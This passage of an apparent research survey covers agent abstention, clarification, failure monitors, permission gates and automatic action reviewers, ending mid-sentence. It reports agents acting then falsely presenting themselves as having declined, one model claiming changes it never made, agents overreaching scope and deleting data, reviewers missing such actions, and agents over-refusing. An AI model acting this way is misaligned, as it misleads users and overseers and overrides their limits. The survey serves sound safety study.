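Matsnev's method uses two scores from the model, because a single confidence score doesn't show whether asking the user a question would help. The model first rates how incomplete the request is, from 0 (one correct reading) to 1 (critical details missing). It then chooses an action and states its confidence that the action will help. If the incompleteness score is 0.5 or more, the model must ask for clarification.

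Matsnev tested this method with five models on simulated online shopping and household tasks, after removing details from half of the requests, such as the colour or material of a product in a shopping request. The method was better at deciding when to ask than two others that use a single confidence figure. This was true for all five models on the shopping tasks and four on the household tasks.

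The results were still uneven. On the household tasks, the request was incomplete in 94% of the runs in which GPT-5.1 asked, but it asked in only 48% of the runs that needed it. On the shopping tasks, the request was incomplete in only 27% of the runs in which it asked, and it asked in 11% of the runs that needed it. Asking at random would have raised the 27% to about 50%, because half of the requests were incomplete. A missing object ("put something in container") is probably easier to notice than a missing colour, which a shopper may not care about.

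The extra self-assessment also slightly lowered average success over all models and tests, from 28.6% when agents only stated their confidence to 27.0% with the two-figure method. In runs that failed only with the two-figure method, Matsnev often found that the agent had reasoned at length about whether the request was complete and then only briefly about the action.

### Asking fewer, better questions

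Another approach is to train a separate model to ask the questions. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on runs from τ-bench's retail tasks. After each tool call, the small model either asks the user a question or stays silent.

In training, the reward for a question is based on how much the question and its answer raise the probability that the model assigns to the user's true goal. If *G* is the text of that goal, *x* the record so far, *Q* the question and *A* the answer, the reward is log *P*(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*) − log *P*(*G* | *x*), divided by the length of *G*. The reward for not asking is zero, so a question that only adds noise is worse than not asking. The simulated user gave details only in reply to specific questions, because otherwise the model could have been rewarded for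 vague ones.

Deng and colleagues then paired the trained model with five agents on new retail tasks and on airline tasks. Average success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task and only 0.3 more steps in total. An untrained model several times larger, Qwen3-8B, asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered success, to 23.0%. In a separate test that varied the maximum number of questions, success rose from about 15% to over 21% at a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell at higher limits. Because the users were simulated, annoyance can't explain the decline. Deng and colleagues attribute it to redundant questions that clutter the prompt and distract the agent.

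The method has a weakness when used for real-world actions, because the question comes after a tool call, when the result suggests something is missing. That is fine after a lookup or a failed call, but too late after a successful cancellation. A deployer would have to put the question before each state-changing action.

### Predicting failure does not always prevent it

A monitor can interrupt any run that seems likely to fail, without identifying what the agent is unsure about. Some monitors predict failure well. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites one with an AUROC of 0.941 on customer-service tasks in telecoms. But a monitor can score well just by recognising hard tasks, even if it can't tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

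Even correct predictions of failure may not help. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) examines critics, which are models that monitor a run and intervene when they predict it will fail. The paper estimates that a critic that predicted every outcome correctly would raise success by only 4 to 8 percentage points, because interrupting an agent partway through has drawbacks. For some agents, an interruption disrupts correct reasoning.

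Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured these costs by restarting 1,864 recorded runs, made by two agents on three benchmarks, from every step except the last. At each restart they gave the agent one of four kinds of help, such as a prompt to reflect or a next action written by a stronger model, and then let it finish. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

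On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated phone and web apps, uncertainty scores identified failing runs moderately well, with an AUROC of up to 0.73. However, the scores that best identified failing runs were not the best at identifying the step where help would work. Help given at a random step of a run that would otherwise have succeeded lowered the average task score by up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

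The formula for imperfect answers explains this. A prediction of failure is an estimate that *p* is low, but the value of stepping in depends on *p*′ − *p*, which can be zero or negative. Li and colleagues therefore trained a monitor on the measured effect of help at each step, and limited how many successful runs it could disturb. Agents with the monitor outperformed unassisted agents in all twelve settings, by 7.8 points on average. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) similarly recommends judging alarms about coding agents by whether the action they trigger fixes the failure.

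These studies measure how many tasks agents complete, which understates the value of an alarm before an irreversible action. If a monitor stops an agent that is about to delete the wrong database, the task still fails, but the company keeps its data.

### Testing whether agents hold back

A test containing only tasks that an agent should decline would give a perfect score to an agent that declines everything. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one task of each pair the agent should act, and in the other a single change gives it a reason not to. For example, a user might mention a 2 pm meeting that the calendar lists at 2 pm in one task and at 3 pm in the other.

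A test can pair two versions of a task, one with a reason to hold back and one without, and give credit only if the agent gets both right. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets one version of every pair wrong, so it scores zero. An agent that ignores the details and acts at random with probability *a* gets both right with probability *a*(1 − *a*), which is at most 25%. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, shows that an unpaired score can mislead. A simple keyword rule agreed with human annotators more often than eight of the ten models did, but it responded to the difference between versions in only 9 of 48 matched pairs.

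AgentAbstain covers eight reasons to hold back. The right-hand column averages the scores of the 17 models tested.

| Reason to hold back | Example | Pairs with both versions right |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting evidence | The user says 2 pm and the calendar says 3 pm | 28% |
| Conflicting constraints | Book a flight out of Paris on the day the user travels there | 33% |
| High stakes without sign of reflection | Post my salary details to the company's Slack channel | 36% |
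| Ambiguous action | "Clean up my Gmail" | 39% |
| Missing detail | Send "the patient's record", with no patient named | 51% |
| Risk discovered on the way | Files in a temporary folder carry a "do not delete" label | 55% |
| Failure of a necessary tool | The third tool of four always returns an error, and nothing can replace it | 56% |
| No suitable tool | Send a Slack message using only email tools | 67% |

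Agents did best when they lacked a tool they needed and worst when they could have finished the task by ignoring a contradiction. This is worrying because a missing tool usually prevents the mistake anyway.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 59.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 was almost level at 59.4%. Gemini was right in 90.5% of the cases where it should have acted and 65.4% of those where it should have held back, while Opus was right in 76.5% and 79.0%. Opus was the only model that was better at holding back than at acting. GPT-4o came last with 33.0%. Each model ran each task once and the margins of error are about 5.5 points, so small differences in rank mean little.

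Newer Claude and Gemini models improved mostly by holding back more accurately, whereas newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models became better at acting but worse at holding back. Agents were also no more careful when a task would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5% of those cases, compared with 61.8% of cases where the user only wanted a report.

When an agent should hold back, it has to say that it is declining or ask a question, so an agent that silently stops is scored as a failure. Silent stops made up 17.8% of these runs. They leave the user without an explanation of what went wrong, but they do no damage. If they counted as successes, the best score would be 74.7%.

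### Acting first and declining afterwards

In 2.6% of the runs where they should have held back, agents took the action and then either said they had declined or raised the problem as if it were still open. Liu and colleagues call this post-hoc abstention. In one task, the user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook, but the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Seven models cancelled the flight and only then pointed out the contradiction. Their messages read like sensible requests for clarification, but the user would have had no ticket.

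GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 did this most often, in about one in ten runs that involved a change. In another case, both noted that a required verification tool was missing and then sent a $500 transfer anyway. Anyone who judges an agent only by its messages will count these runs as good judgement.

Liu and colleagues checked when the agent first saw the evidence for the three reasons that only appear once work has begun. In 74% of the failures, a tool had already returned the evidence and the agent carried on regardless. In 23% the agent never came across it, and in 3% the agent acted too early to have seen it. More lookups would therefore prevent only a minority of these failures.

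### Results from late 2026

The newest models in AgentAbstain date from spring 2026. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (November 2026), which tested models from later that year, suggests that they ask more readily but can still miss an ambiguity that their tools don't show. The study used requests that could refer to more than one record. When the tool returned only the first match, without indicating that there were others, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 acted almost as often as they did on a clear instruction, with a difference of at most 3.75 percentage points. When a note came with the match, these three models mostly asked, while most earlier agents kept acting.

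Changing the tool may therefore help more than changing the model. Among 18 agents that usually act on a clear instruction, a second matching record reduced acting by 38 points more when the tool listed both records than when it returned one record and a count. So the travel assistant's search for "Friday flight to Denver" should return flights on both Fridays.

Recent models do very well when the condition for acting is explicit. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), users pressed agents to make a change that required valid verification. Two GPT-6 models never made the change without it in 960 conversations each, and acted on at least 98% of verified requests. Weaker models were less dependable. Ministral 8B rarely acted without verification but refused half of the verified requests, and in a fifth of them it said it had made the change when it hadn't. A valid code is much easier to recognise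 than an ambiguous request, so these results support turning judgements into explicit conditions where possible. They don't show that the GPT-6 models would do equally well on AgentAbstain.

### Telling the agent to quit

The easiest remedy is to add a few sentences to the agent's instructions. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models on the 144 scenarios of ToolEmu, a test suite in which a language model simulates the tools. The scenarios involve things like bank accounts, medical records and smart locks. The requests are harmless but leave out something important. In one, the agent has to give "Alice Smith" delivery access without knowing for certain which person that is.

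Each model ran with three sets of instructions. The first did not mention quitting, and the second allowed the agent to quit at any time. The third required it to quit if it could not rule out bad consequences or needed more information or knowledge to act safely. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rated each run for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

Permission to quit raised the average safety score by only 0.17, while the duty to quit raised it by 0.39 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet changed the most. Its safety score rose from 1.02 to 2.23, and it quit 72% of the tasks. The Llama models hardly ever quit and gained little. GPT-5 was already much safer than the others, and its score rose from 1.80 to 2.13 while it quit only 12% of the tasks.

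The loss of helpfulness, tiny in this test, would probably be larger in ordinary work. Every scenario contained a trap, and all the models except GPT-5 started with helpfulness scores below 1.2, so quitting could not lower their scores much. The test also had no matching set of safe tasks to show how often agents quit unnecessarily. An agent that literally followed the instruction to quit unless it can rule out bad consequences would stop nearly all work, because the instruction makes no allowance for the benefit of acting or the size of the loss.

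AgentAbstain tests agents on pairs of requests, one they should act on and one they should hold back from. Liu and colleagues added a strict instruction to check each request for problems, and to refuse or ask if any check failed. The share of pairs handled correctly rose from 40.1% to 62.9% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 36.9% to 58.2% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It fell from 59.1% to 51.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, which was already cautious. That model held back correctly 13.9 points more often but acted correctly 19.7 points less often.

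The instruction may still be a good idea for Opus, because paired accuracy treats both kinds of error as equally common and equally harmful, which they seldom are. Suppose 1% of real requests contain a reason to hold back, each failure to do so causes a loss *L*, and completing any other request brings a benefit *B*. The instruction is then worth using if 0.01 × 13.9 × *L* is more than 0.99 × 19.7 × *B*, which is when *L* is more than about 140 times *B*. For Gemini 3 Flash, the threshold is about 22 times. A deployer could reasonably use the instruction for an agent that makes bank transfers and leave it out for one that tidies calendars.

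### Trying to prove the action wrong

An agent that looks for reasons to go ahead will often find them. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, give the example of splitting a dinner bill among the guests. The agent can confirm the amount and the guest list and still charge somebody who cancelled by message. Their method, BlackSwan, has the agent look for evidence against each state-changing action before executing it. It has three steps:

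1. The agent states what the action should achieve.
2. It lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, without looking anything up.
3. It tests each suspicion against what it has already seen or with new lookups. If it confirms one, it withholds the action and drafts another.

In the dinner example, the agent might suspect that someone on the guest list didn't come, and then search the messages. The agent has to write down its doubts before looking anything up, because otherwise it might raise only those it expects to dismiss.

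Oh and colleagues tested BlackSwan mainly on AppWorld, using Qwen3.5-27B. On the harder set of 417 tasks, BlackSwan raised completion from 58.4% without checking to 84.7%. ACCORD, a method that checks whether the conditions for an action hold, reached 63.5% in their own version of it and 69.8% in its original paper. BlackSwan left about 26% fewer unwanted side effects and 39% fewer wrong values than ACCORD. On a simulated shopping site, it raised success from 38.1% to 50.8%.

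A further experiment, without the model's extended reasoning mode, supports fixing the list in advance:

| How the agent checks | Suspicions or conditions written down first | Formed while checking |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for ways the action could be wrong | 81.6% | 72.7% |
| Looks for what the action requires | 76.0% | 72.6% |

Looking for faults made almost no difference unless the agent committed to a list first, so telling an agent to "double-check for mistakes" is probably not enough.

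The main drawback is the extra computation. With three of the four models tested, BlackSwan completed between 1.39 and 2.25 times as many tasks as the unchecked agent, at 1.5 to 9.4 times the cost. It also rejected more than half of the proposed actions, compared with 8.4% for ACCORD, which adds delay. Under the rule for asking, spending an extra dollar on lookups makes sense before a $10,000 transfer but not before archiving an email.

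BlackSwan can't settle a truly ambiguous request, because no lookup can show which Friday the customer means. The agent may keep raising the same suspicion, which Oh and colleagues suggest treating as a signal to ask the user. The method also executes an action if a suspicion remains unresolved. This is reasonable for actions that are easy to undo, since some doubts disappear only once the action has run. Before an irreversible action, the agent should ask or stop.

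## Limiting and checking actions before they take effect

Asking, stopping and looking for faults all depend on the agent, or a model attached to it, registering uncertainty. A deployer also needs protections that work when the agent is confidently wrong. The table lists seven, in the order they would apply to a cancellation by the travel assistant.

| Protection | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
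|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Actions the job never needs, such as deleting a customer's profile | Wrong use of a permitted tool, such as cancelling the wrong flight | Set-up work, and jobs that stall for lack of a tool |
| Separate test and production access | A test run that cancels a real booking | Any mistake made on the live system | Keeping a second, realistic copy of the system |
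| Preview | Details that look wrong to a reader, such as the date | Effects that the preview doesn't list | Time to build it and read it |
| Approval | Mistakes the approver notices | Mistakes the approver overlooks or can't see | Waiting, and people's attention |
| Fresh check of current state | Changes based on an outdated record | A plan that was wrong from the start | One more lookup, and some rejected proposals |
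| Controlled execution | Double bookings and runaway loops | A single wrong action | Engineering work, and slower batches |
| Undo | Lasting damage from errors that somebody notices in time | Sent messages, lost seats and errors found too late | Storage, and a delay before deletions become final |

### Permissions and separate environments

An agent can't misuse a tool it doesn't have. *Earning the Right to Act*, from the online legal-services company LegalZoom, describes applying this principle to an agent that repairs faulty customer records. Before the model receives its list of tools, the harness removes every tool that can write to a record. The model can only call a tool that proposes a change, which then appears in a Slack thread with buttons to approve or reject it. After approval, separate software makes the change.

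Removing tools works less well when a remaining tool is very general. A tool that runs shell commands can do almost anything the agent's credentials permit, so the deployer has to narrow the credentials too. For example, the travel assistant's account might be able to change only the current customer's reservations and refund at most $300.

People tend to give agents more permissions over time, because every refusal interrupts somebody's work. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules covered an interpreter such as Python, which can run any program the agent writes.

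A test environment protects live data only if nothing in it can reach the live system, which was not the case at PocketOS. A deployer can check for this by collecting every credential the agent could find in the test environment and confirming that each one fails when used for a harmless lookup in the live system.

### Previews

A preview shows what a call will do before it runs. The harness should build the preview from the call and the database, because an agent that has made a mistake may repeat it in its own description, as in the earlier refund case. For bulk actions, the most useful line may be the number of items affected. That number would probably have stopped the September deletion, which affected over seven times as many files as the old mirror held.

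*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the content of a preview matters. Eighty volunteers, divided into four groups, each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke limits the user had set. In one example, the user allowed an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asked to send a file built from the raw invoices.

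| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

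Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The last step only rearranged the facts, and its benefit is uncertain because the margin of error includes zero.

The best preview took about 17 seconds longer to read than the short description. If 1 request in 1,000 is unsafe, and approvers do as well as these volunteers, the longer preview prevents one unsafe approval for every 15 hours of extra reading. If 1 in 50 is unsafe, it prevents one for about every 46 minutes. Detailed previews are therefore most useful for the few kinds of action where errors are common or serious. Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and approvers would probably do worse when unsafe requests are rare.

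### Fresh checks and controlled execution

An approval request can wait in a thread for minutes or hours, and the record can change in that time. Before LegalZoom's software applies an approved change, it rereads the record and rejects the change if the current values differ from those the proposal was based on. In the travel example, this check would block the agent's change if the customer had already moved the flight by phone. It would not detect that the agent had chosen the wrong Friday, because the reservation would still match the values in the record when the agent made its proposal.

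A record can still change in the short time between the check and the action. Many databases can guard against this by making the action conditional, so that a cancellation goes through only if the reservation is still at the version the approver saw.

The harness should then run exactly the call that the person approved, and only once. If the agent changes the amount or recipient after approval, it needs new approval. To prevent repeats, the harness can give each approved action a unique number, and the booking system can ignore a second request with the same number. The agent can then safely retry after an ambiguous reply like those in AGIBenchmark, where the first attempt had often succeeded.

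Another LegalZoom agent, which investigates technical incidents, began a new investigation each time it restarted, without taking account of earlier ones. As a result, a single incident produced several conflicting reports and duplicate code changes. The company fixed this by making the agent search for earlier work first and by preventing simultaneous runs. For bulk jobs, a harness can also run the first few actions and check the results before continuing.

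LegalZoom requires human approval for changes to production data and accepts the resulting delay. In the stricter version of its process, the approver must be someone other than the proposer, but the company treats that rule as adjustable because it is hard for a small on-call team to follow. LegalZoom gives no error rates from before or after it introduced these controls, so its account is a good design example but weak evidence of how much they help.

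### Why the agent must not be able to reach the backups

The simplest form of undo is a delay before a deletion becomes final, like the 48 hours that Railway now allows. Such a delay hardly helps if a mistake usually takes three months to notice.

Backups cover longer periods, but they only help if the mistake that destroys the original can't also destroy the copy. Suppose an agent deletes a live database in 1 of every 1,000 runs, and restoring from backup fails 1 time in 100 for unrelated reasons. The chance of permanent loss is then 1 in 100,000 per run. If the agent's command also deletes the backups, the chance is 1 in 1,000, the same as without backups.

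A backup can be lost along with the original if both are on the same storage, if one credential can delete both, or if the backup updates automatically and repeats the deletion. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that PocketOS kept its backups on the same volume as its live data.

It is safer to let the agent create backups but allow only a separate account, whose credentials the agent never sees, to delete or overwrite them. The company should keep backups for longer than errors usually take to surface. If it keeps them for 30 days and discovers a wrong edit after 90, every backup contains the error. The company also has to practise restoring backups and accept that a restoration loses whatever people did after the last one.

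### What a 93% approval rate shows

Human approval is the most common of these protections and probably the most overestimated. Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A 93% approval rate doesn't by itself show whether users are paying attention. If 7% of prompts deserve a refusal, a user who reads each one carefully will accept 93%, but so will a user who refuses about one prompt in fourteen at random. The random user will also let through about 93% of the bad prompts. Most commands a coding agent proposes are harmless, so even a careful user should have a high approval rate. To measure attention, researchers need to know what share of the dangerous prompts users refuse.

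In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permissions. 47.7% said they read prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If so, the average approval rate doesn't show that people read more carefully when it matters, although they may overstate their own care.

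Anthropic published a more direct test in August 2026. A research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a prompt to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, and this drop is much better evidence of fatigue than the 93% figure.

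The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own data. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it was making an automatic reviewer the default. That reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The published totals give this breakdown:

| | Reviewer blocked the command | Reviewer allowed it |
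|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Having a tired person check commands after the automatic reviewer seems to add little (see the right-hand column). The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. If human and automatic misses were unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16.

People can supervise agents much better in other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions. The prompts were few and in plain language, and over a third concerned something the user hadn't asked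 for, which probably explains much of the difference from the coding study.

Cutting the number of prompts did not make Yan's participants more careful. When a model screened the actions first, people saw 10 prompts instead of 18 and blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions. A third group wrote rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. They could have chosen "never" for a category such as spending money, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Some of them may have wanted what they approved, since a traveller might want a lounge pass.

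### Letting another model review the actions

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model decides whether an action may run. Anthropic introduced the mode on 24 March 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

The reviewer doesn't see every action. In the version Anthropic described at launch, the harness sorts them into three groups:

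- Tools that only read, and calls that match a user's narrow "always allow" rules, run without review.
- File edits inside the project folder also run without review, on the reasoning that people can inspect and reverse them through version control.
- Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

A fast filter first gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the reviewer model checks the action again and reasons before deciding. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to take over.

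Anthropic tested the reviewer on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees and on 52 real overreaching actions. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions. Adding the second look made the product usable by reducing blocked ordinary calls to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of overreaching actions missed to 17%.

Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine misses, too few for a precise estimate. A standard method for small samples, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range of

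(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of cases and *z* = 1.96. With *p* = 9/52 and *n* = 52, this is (0.210 ± 0.109)/1.074, or about 9% to 30%. So if an agent attempts 100 overreaching actions of this kind in a year, the reviewer might let through 9 of them or 30. Getting the margin down to five points either way would take about 220 cases.

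The interval accounts only for random sampling error. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the sample leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this test set when tuning the fast filter, which may have made the result look better than it should.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but mistook consent to something related for consent to this action. One user said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the reviewer took this as permission to force-push, which overwrites a branch's shared history, although the user had never mentioned overwriting anything. In other cases, the user had approved one similar action earlier. A reviewer for a travel agent would make the same mistake if it treated "yes, change my Friday flight" as permission to cancel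 the return flight too. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

The share of blocks that are false alarms also depends on how often the agent overreaches. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 does. Among 10,000 actions, the reviewer would correctly block about 8 and, at a 0.4% false-positive rate, wrongly block about 40, so roughly five out of six blocks would be false alarms. If each block prompted the user, users would soon learn to dismiss the prompts. Sending blocks back to the agent avoids this, but the agent then has to retry.

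Cursor, the coding tool that PocketOS was using, has a similar reviewer. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, reports that it blocks around 4% of the actions it examines and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. The reviewer can open files before deciding, which helps when a command like "python script.py" doesn't show what the script does. The article is a vendor's account and gives no miss rate, so it shows that the reviewer seldom interrupts people but not that it catches dangerous actions. The 4% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.4% because it counts correct blocks as well as false alarms.

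The August figures suggest that Anthropic's reviewer is an improvement for people who have stopped reading prompts. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work, and a model graded the harm. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but points to the 11% of dangerous commands that the reviewer let through. He prefers to keep harmful tools and data out of an agent's reach. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

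### When the request leaves out the limits

Automatic reviewers do far worse on vague requests. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks soon after auto mode appeared, and 81% of the overreaching actions went through. More than a third of all state-changing actions were file edits inside the project, which the reviewer never saw. Among the 160 actions it examined, the reviewer missed 70% of the overreaching ones and blocked 32% of the permitted ones. The tasks were chosen to be hard to judge, so these results don't contradict Anthropic's 17% figure, but they make it a poor guide to how the reviewer handles vague instructions.

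*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) helps explain the failures. In its experiment, Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code were given the same 128 tasks and proposed 143 out-of-scope actions. The products' reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of these actions, but 132 of the 143 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any tool result. For example, a user asked an agent to delete old files without saying that they meant only their own.

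Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated the permitted environment, owner and component, and submitted the same actions again.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which changing the threshold could not have achieved. Stronger reviewing models did not reduce the misses for Codex or Qwen Code. The agents improved even more than the reviewers, proposing no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs when they repeated the tasks with the added sentence. However, the sentences came from the benchmark's answer key and so left nothing out, whereas a real user's rules would have gaps. Claude Code's figures are also based on only 24 out-of-scope actions, of which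 its reviewer misjudged 13, 10 and 16 in three separate rounds.

Stating the limits doesn't help if the reviewer can't tell what an action will affect. Claude Code's reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the results of those calls. Anthropic found that adding the agent's messages and tool results made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. But without tool results, the reviewer can't tell whether an agent looked up a job number or made it up. Yang and colleagues ran a common test procedure with nine models. Reviewers that knew the limits missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations when they couldn't see tool results and 4% when they could. Without stated limits, tool results did not reduce misses overall, which may be why Anthropic saw no benefit from them.

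In one round with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised and medium risk but still approved 16 of them, usually because the harm looked small or reversible. A deployer who wants a limit to hold regardless of apparent risk should enforce it in the tool's permissions, so that it doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic published a study of agents in use in February 2026, before auto mode, when Claude Code asked for approval by default. Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar span of experience, users' interruptions of the agent rose from 5% of turns to about 9%.

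Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise as they gain experience, from checking each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting. Some of the evidence is consistent with this. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

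Growing complacency could produce the same figures. Users who approve each step can object by refusing a prompt, but once they switch to automatic approval, they can object only by interrupting. If users refuse 7% of prompts, a turn with five prompts has about a 30% chance of at least one refusal. Interruptions could therefore rise from 5% to 9% of turns while total objections fell. Users also made 17% of interruptions because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and noticing that needn't take careful supervision. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder work.

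The two groups may also contain different kinds of people. The study covered users who had signed up since 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by its publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have trusted agents more from the start. To separate skill from complacency, researchers would need to measure how often people stop a harmful action before it runs, and whether the same people do so more or less often as they gain experience. The planted-command test measured something similar for prompts, but nobody seems to have measured it for people who watch an agent and interrupt.

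The study also sampled nearly a million tool calls from companies and developers who build on Anthropic's models. Of these calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, as when an agent emails a customer. Claude assigned these labels from the context of each call. Anthropic checked labels by hand and found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper bound. Claude also couldn't always tell a real action from a simulated one.

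Because irreversible actions are so rare, small labelling errors greatly affect their estimated share. If Claude wrongly labelled just 0.4% of the reversible calls as irreversible, half of the calls in the reported 0.8% would be mislabelled. If it instead missed half of the irreversible calls, the true share would be 1.6%. The sample also gives most weight to agents that make many calls, especially coding agents. An agent that writes to customers all day would have a far higher share of irreversible calls.

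If roughly 0.8% of tool calls are irreversible, a harness that asked a person about only those calls would produce about eight prompts per 1,000, few enough to read with a full preview. Someone would have to mark the irreversible tools in advance. About half of Waghmare and Sufi's labels changed on review, which suggests that a first attempt would miss some. A deployer can reduce that risk by treating every unmarked state-changing tool as irreversible until someone has tried undoing its effects.

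## How much evidence justifies more autonomy

Suppose the travel company's assistant handles 1,000 trial rebookings and reviewers find no errors. The company can then be fairly confident that the error rate is below 0.3%. This assumes that the trials resemble later use and don't share causes of failure, that the reviewers notice every mistake, and that nobody changes the assistant afterwards. Even then, the trials provide almost no evidence about an error that happens once in 100,000 bookings.

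### Why average success is not enough

Two assistants that each complete 80% of their test tasks can need very different supervision. If one fails on every group booking and nothing else, the company can send group bookings to staff. That doesn't work if the other fails on a random fifth of all tasks, because the company can't predict which tasks those will be.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures four properties besides accuracy, which it takes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

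| Property | What it means | How they tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The agent gets the same result when it repeats a task | Five runs of each task |
| Robustness | The agent copes with rephrased requests, tool faults and new data formats | Five paraphrases per task, faults injected with a probability of 20%, and altered tool formats |
| Predictability | The agent's confidence matches its success | The agent rated its confidence after each task |
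| Safety | The agent rarely breaks rules, and does little harm when it does | GPT-4o looked for violations in the record of each run |

The study covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. It used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant work such as web research, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench.

Their formula for outcome consistency is

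*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p̂*<sub>*t*</sub> − 1)²,

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p̂*<sub>*t*</sub> is the share of runs on task *t* that succeed. Take ten tasks with five runs each. An agent that always succeeds on eight tasks and always fails on the other two scores 1 on every task, so *C* = 1. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five on every task scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Both have 80% accuracy. With only five runs per task, chance inflates low scores, and an agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2 instead of 0.

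The safety score is one minus the probability of a violation times its average severity:

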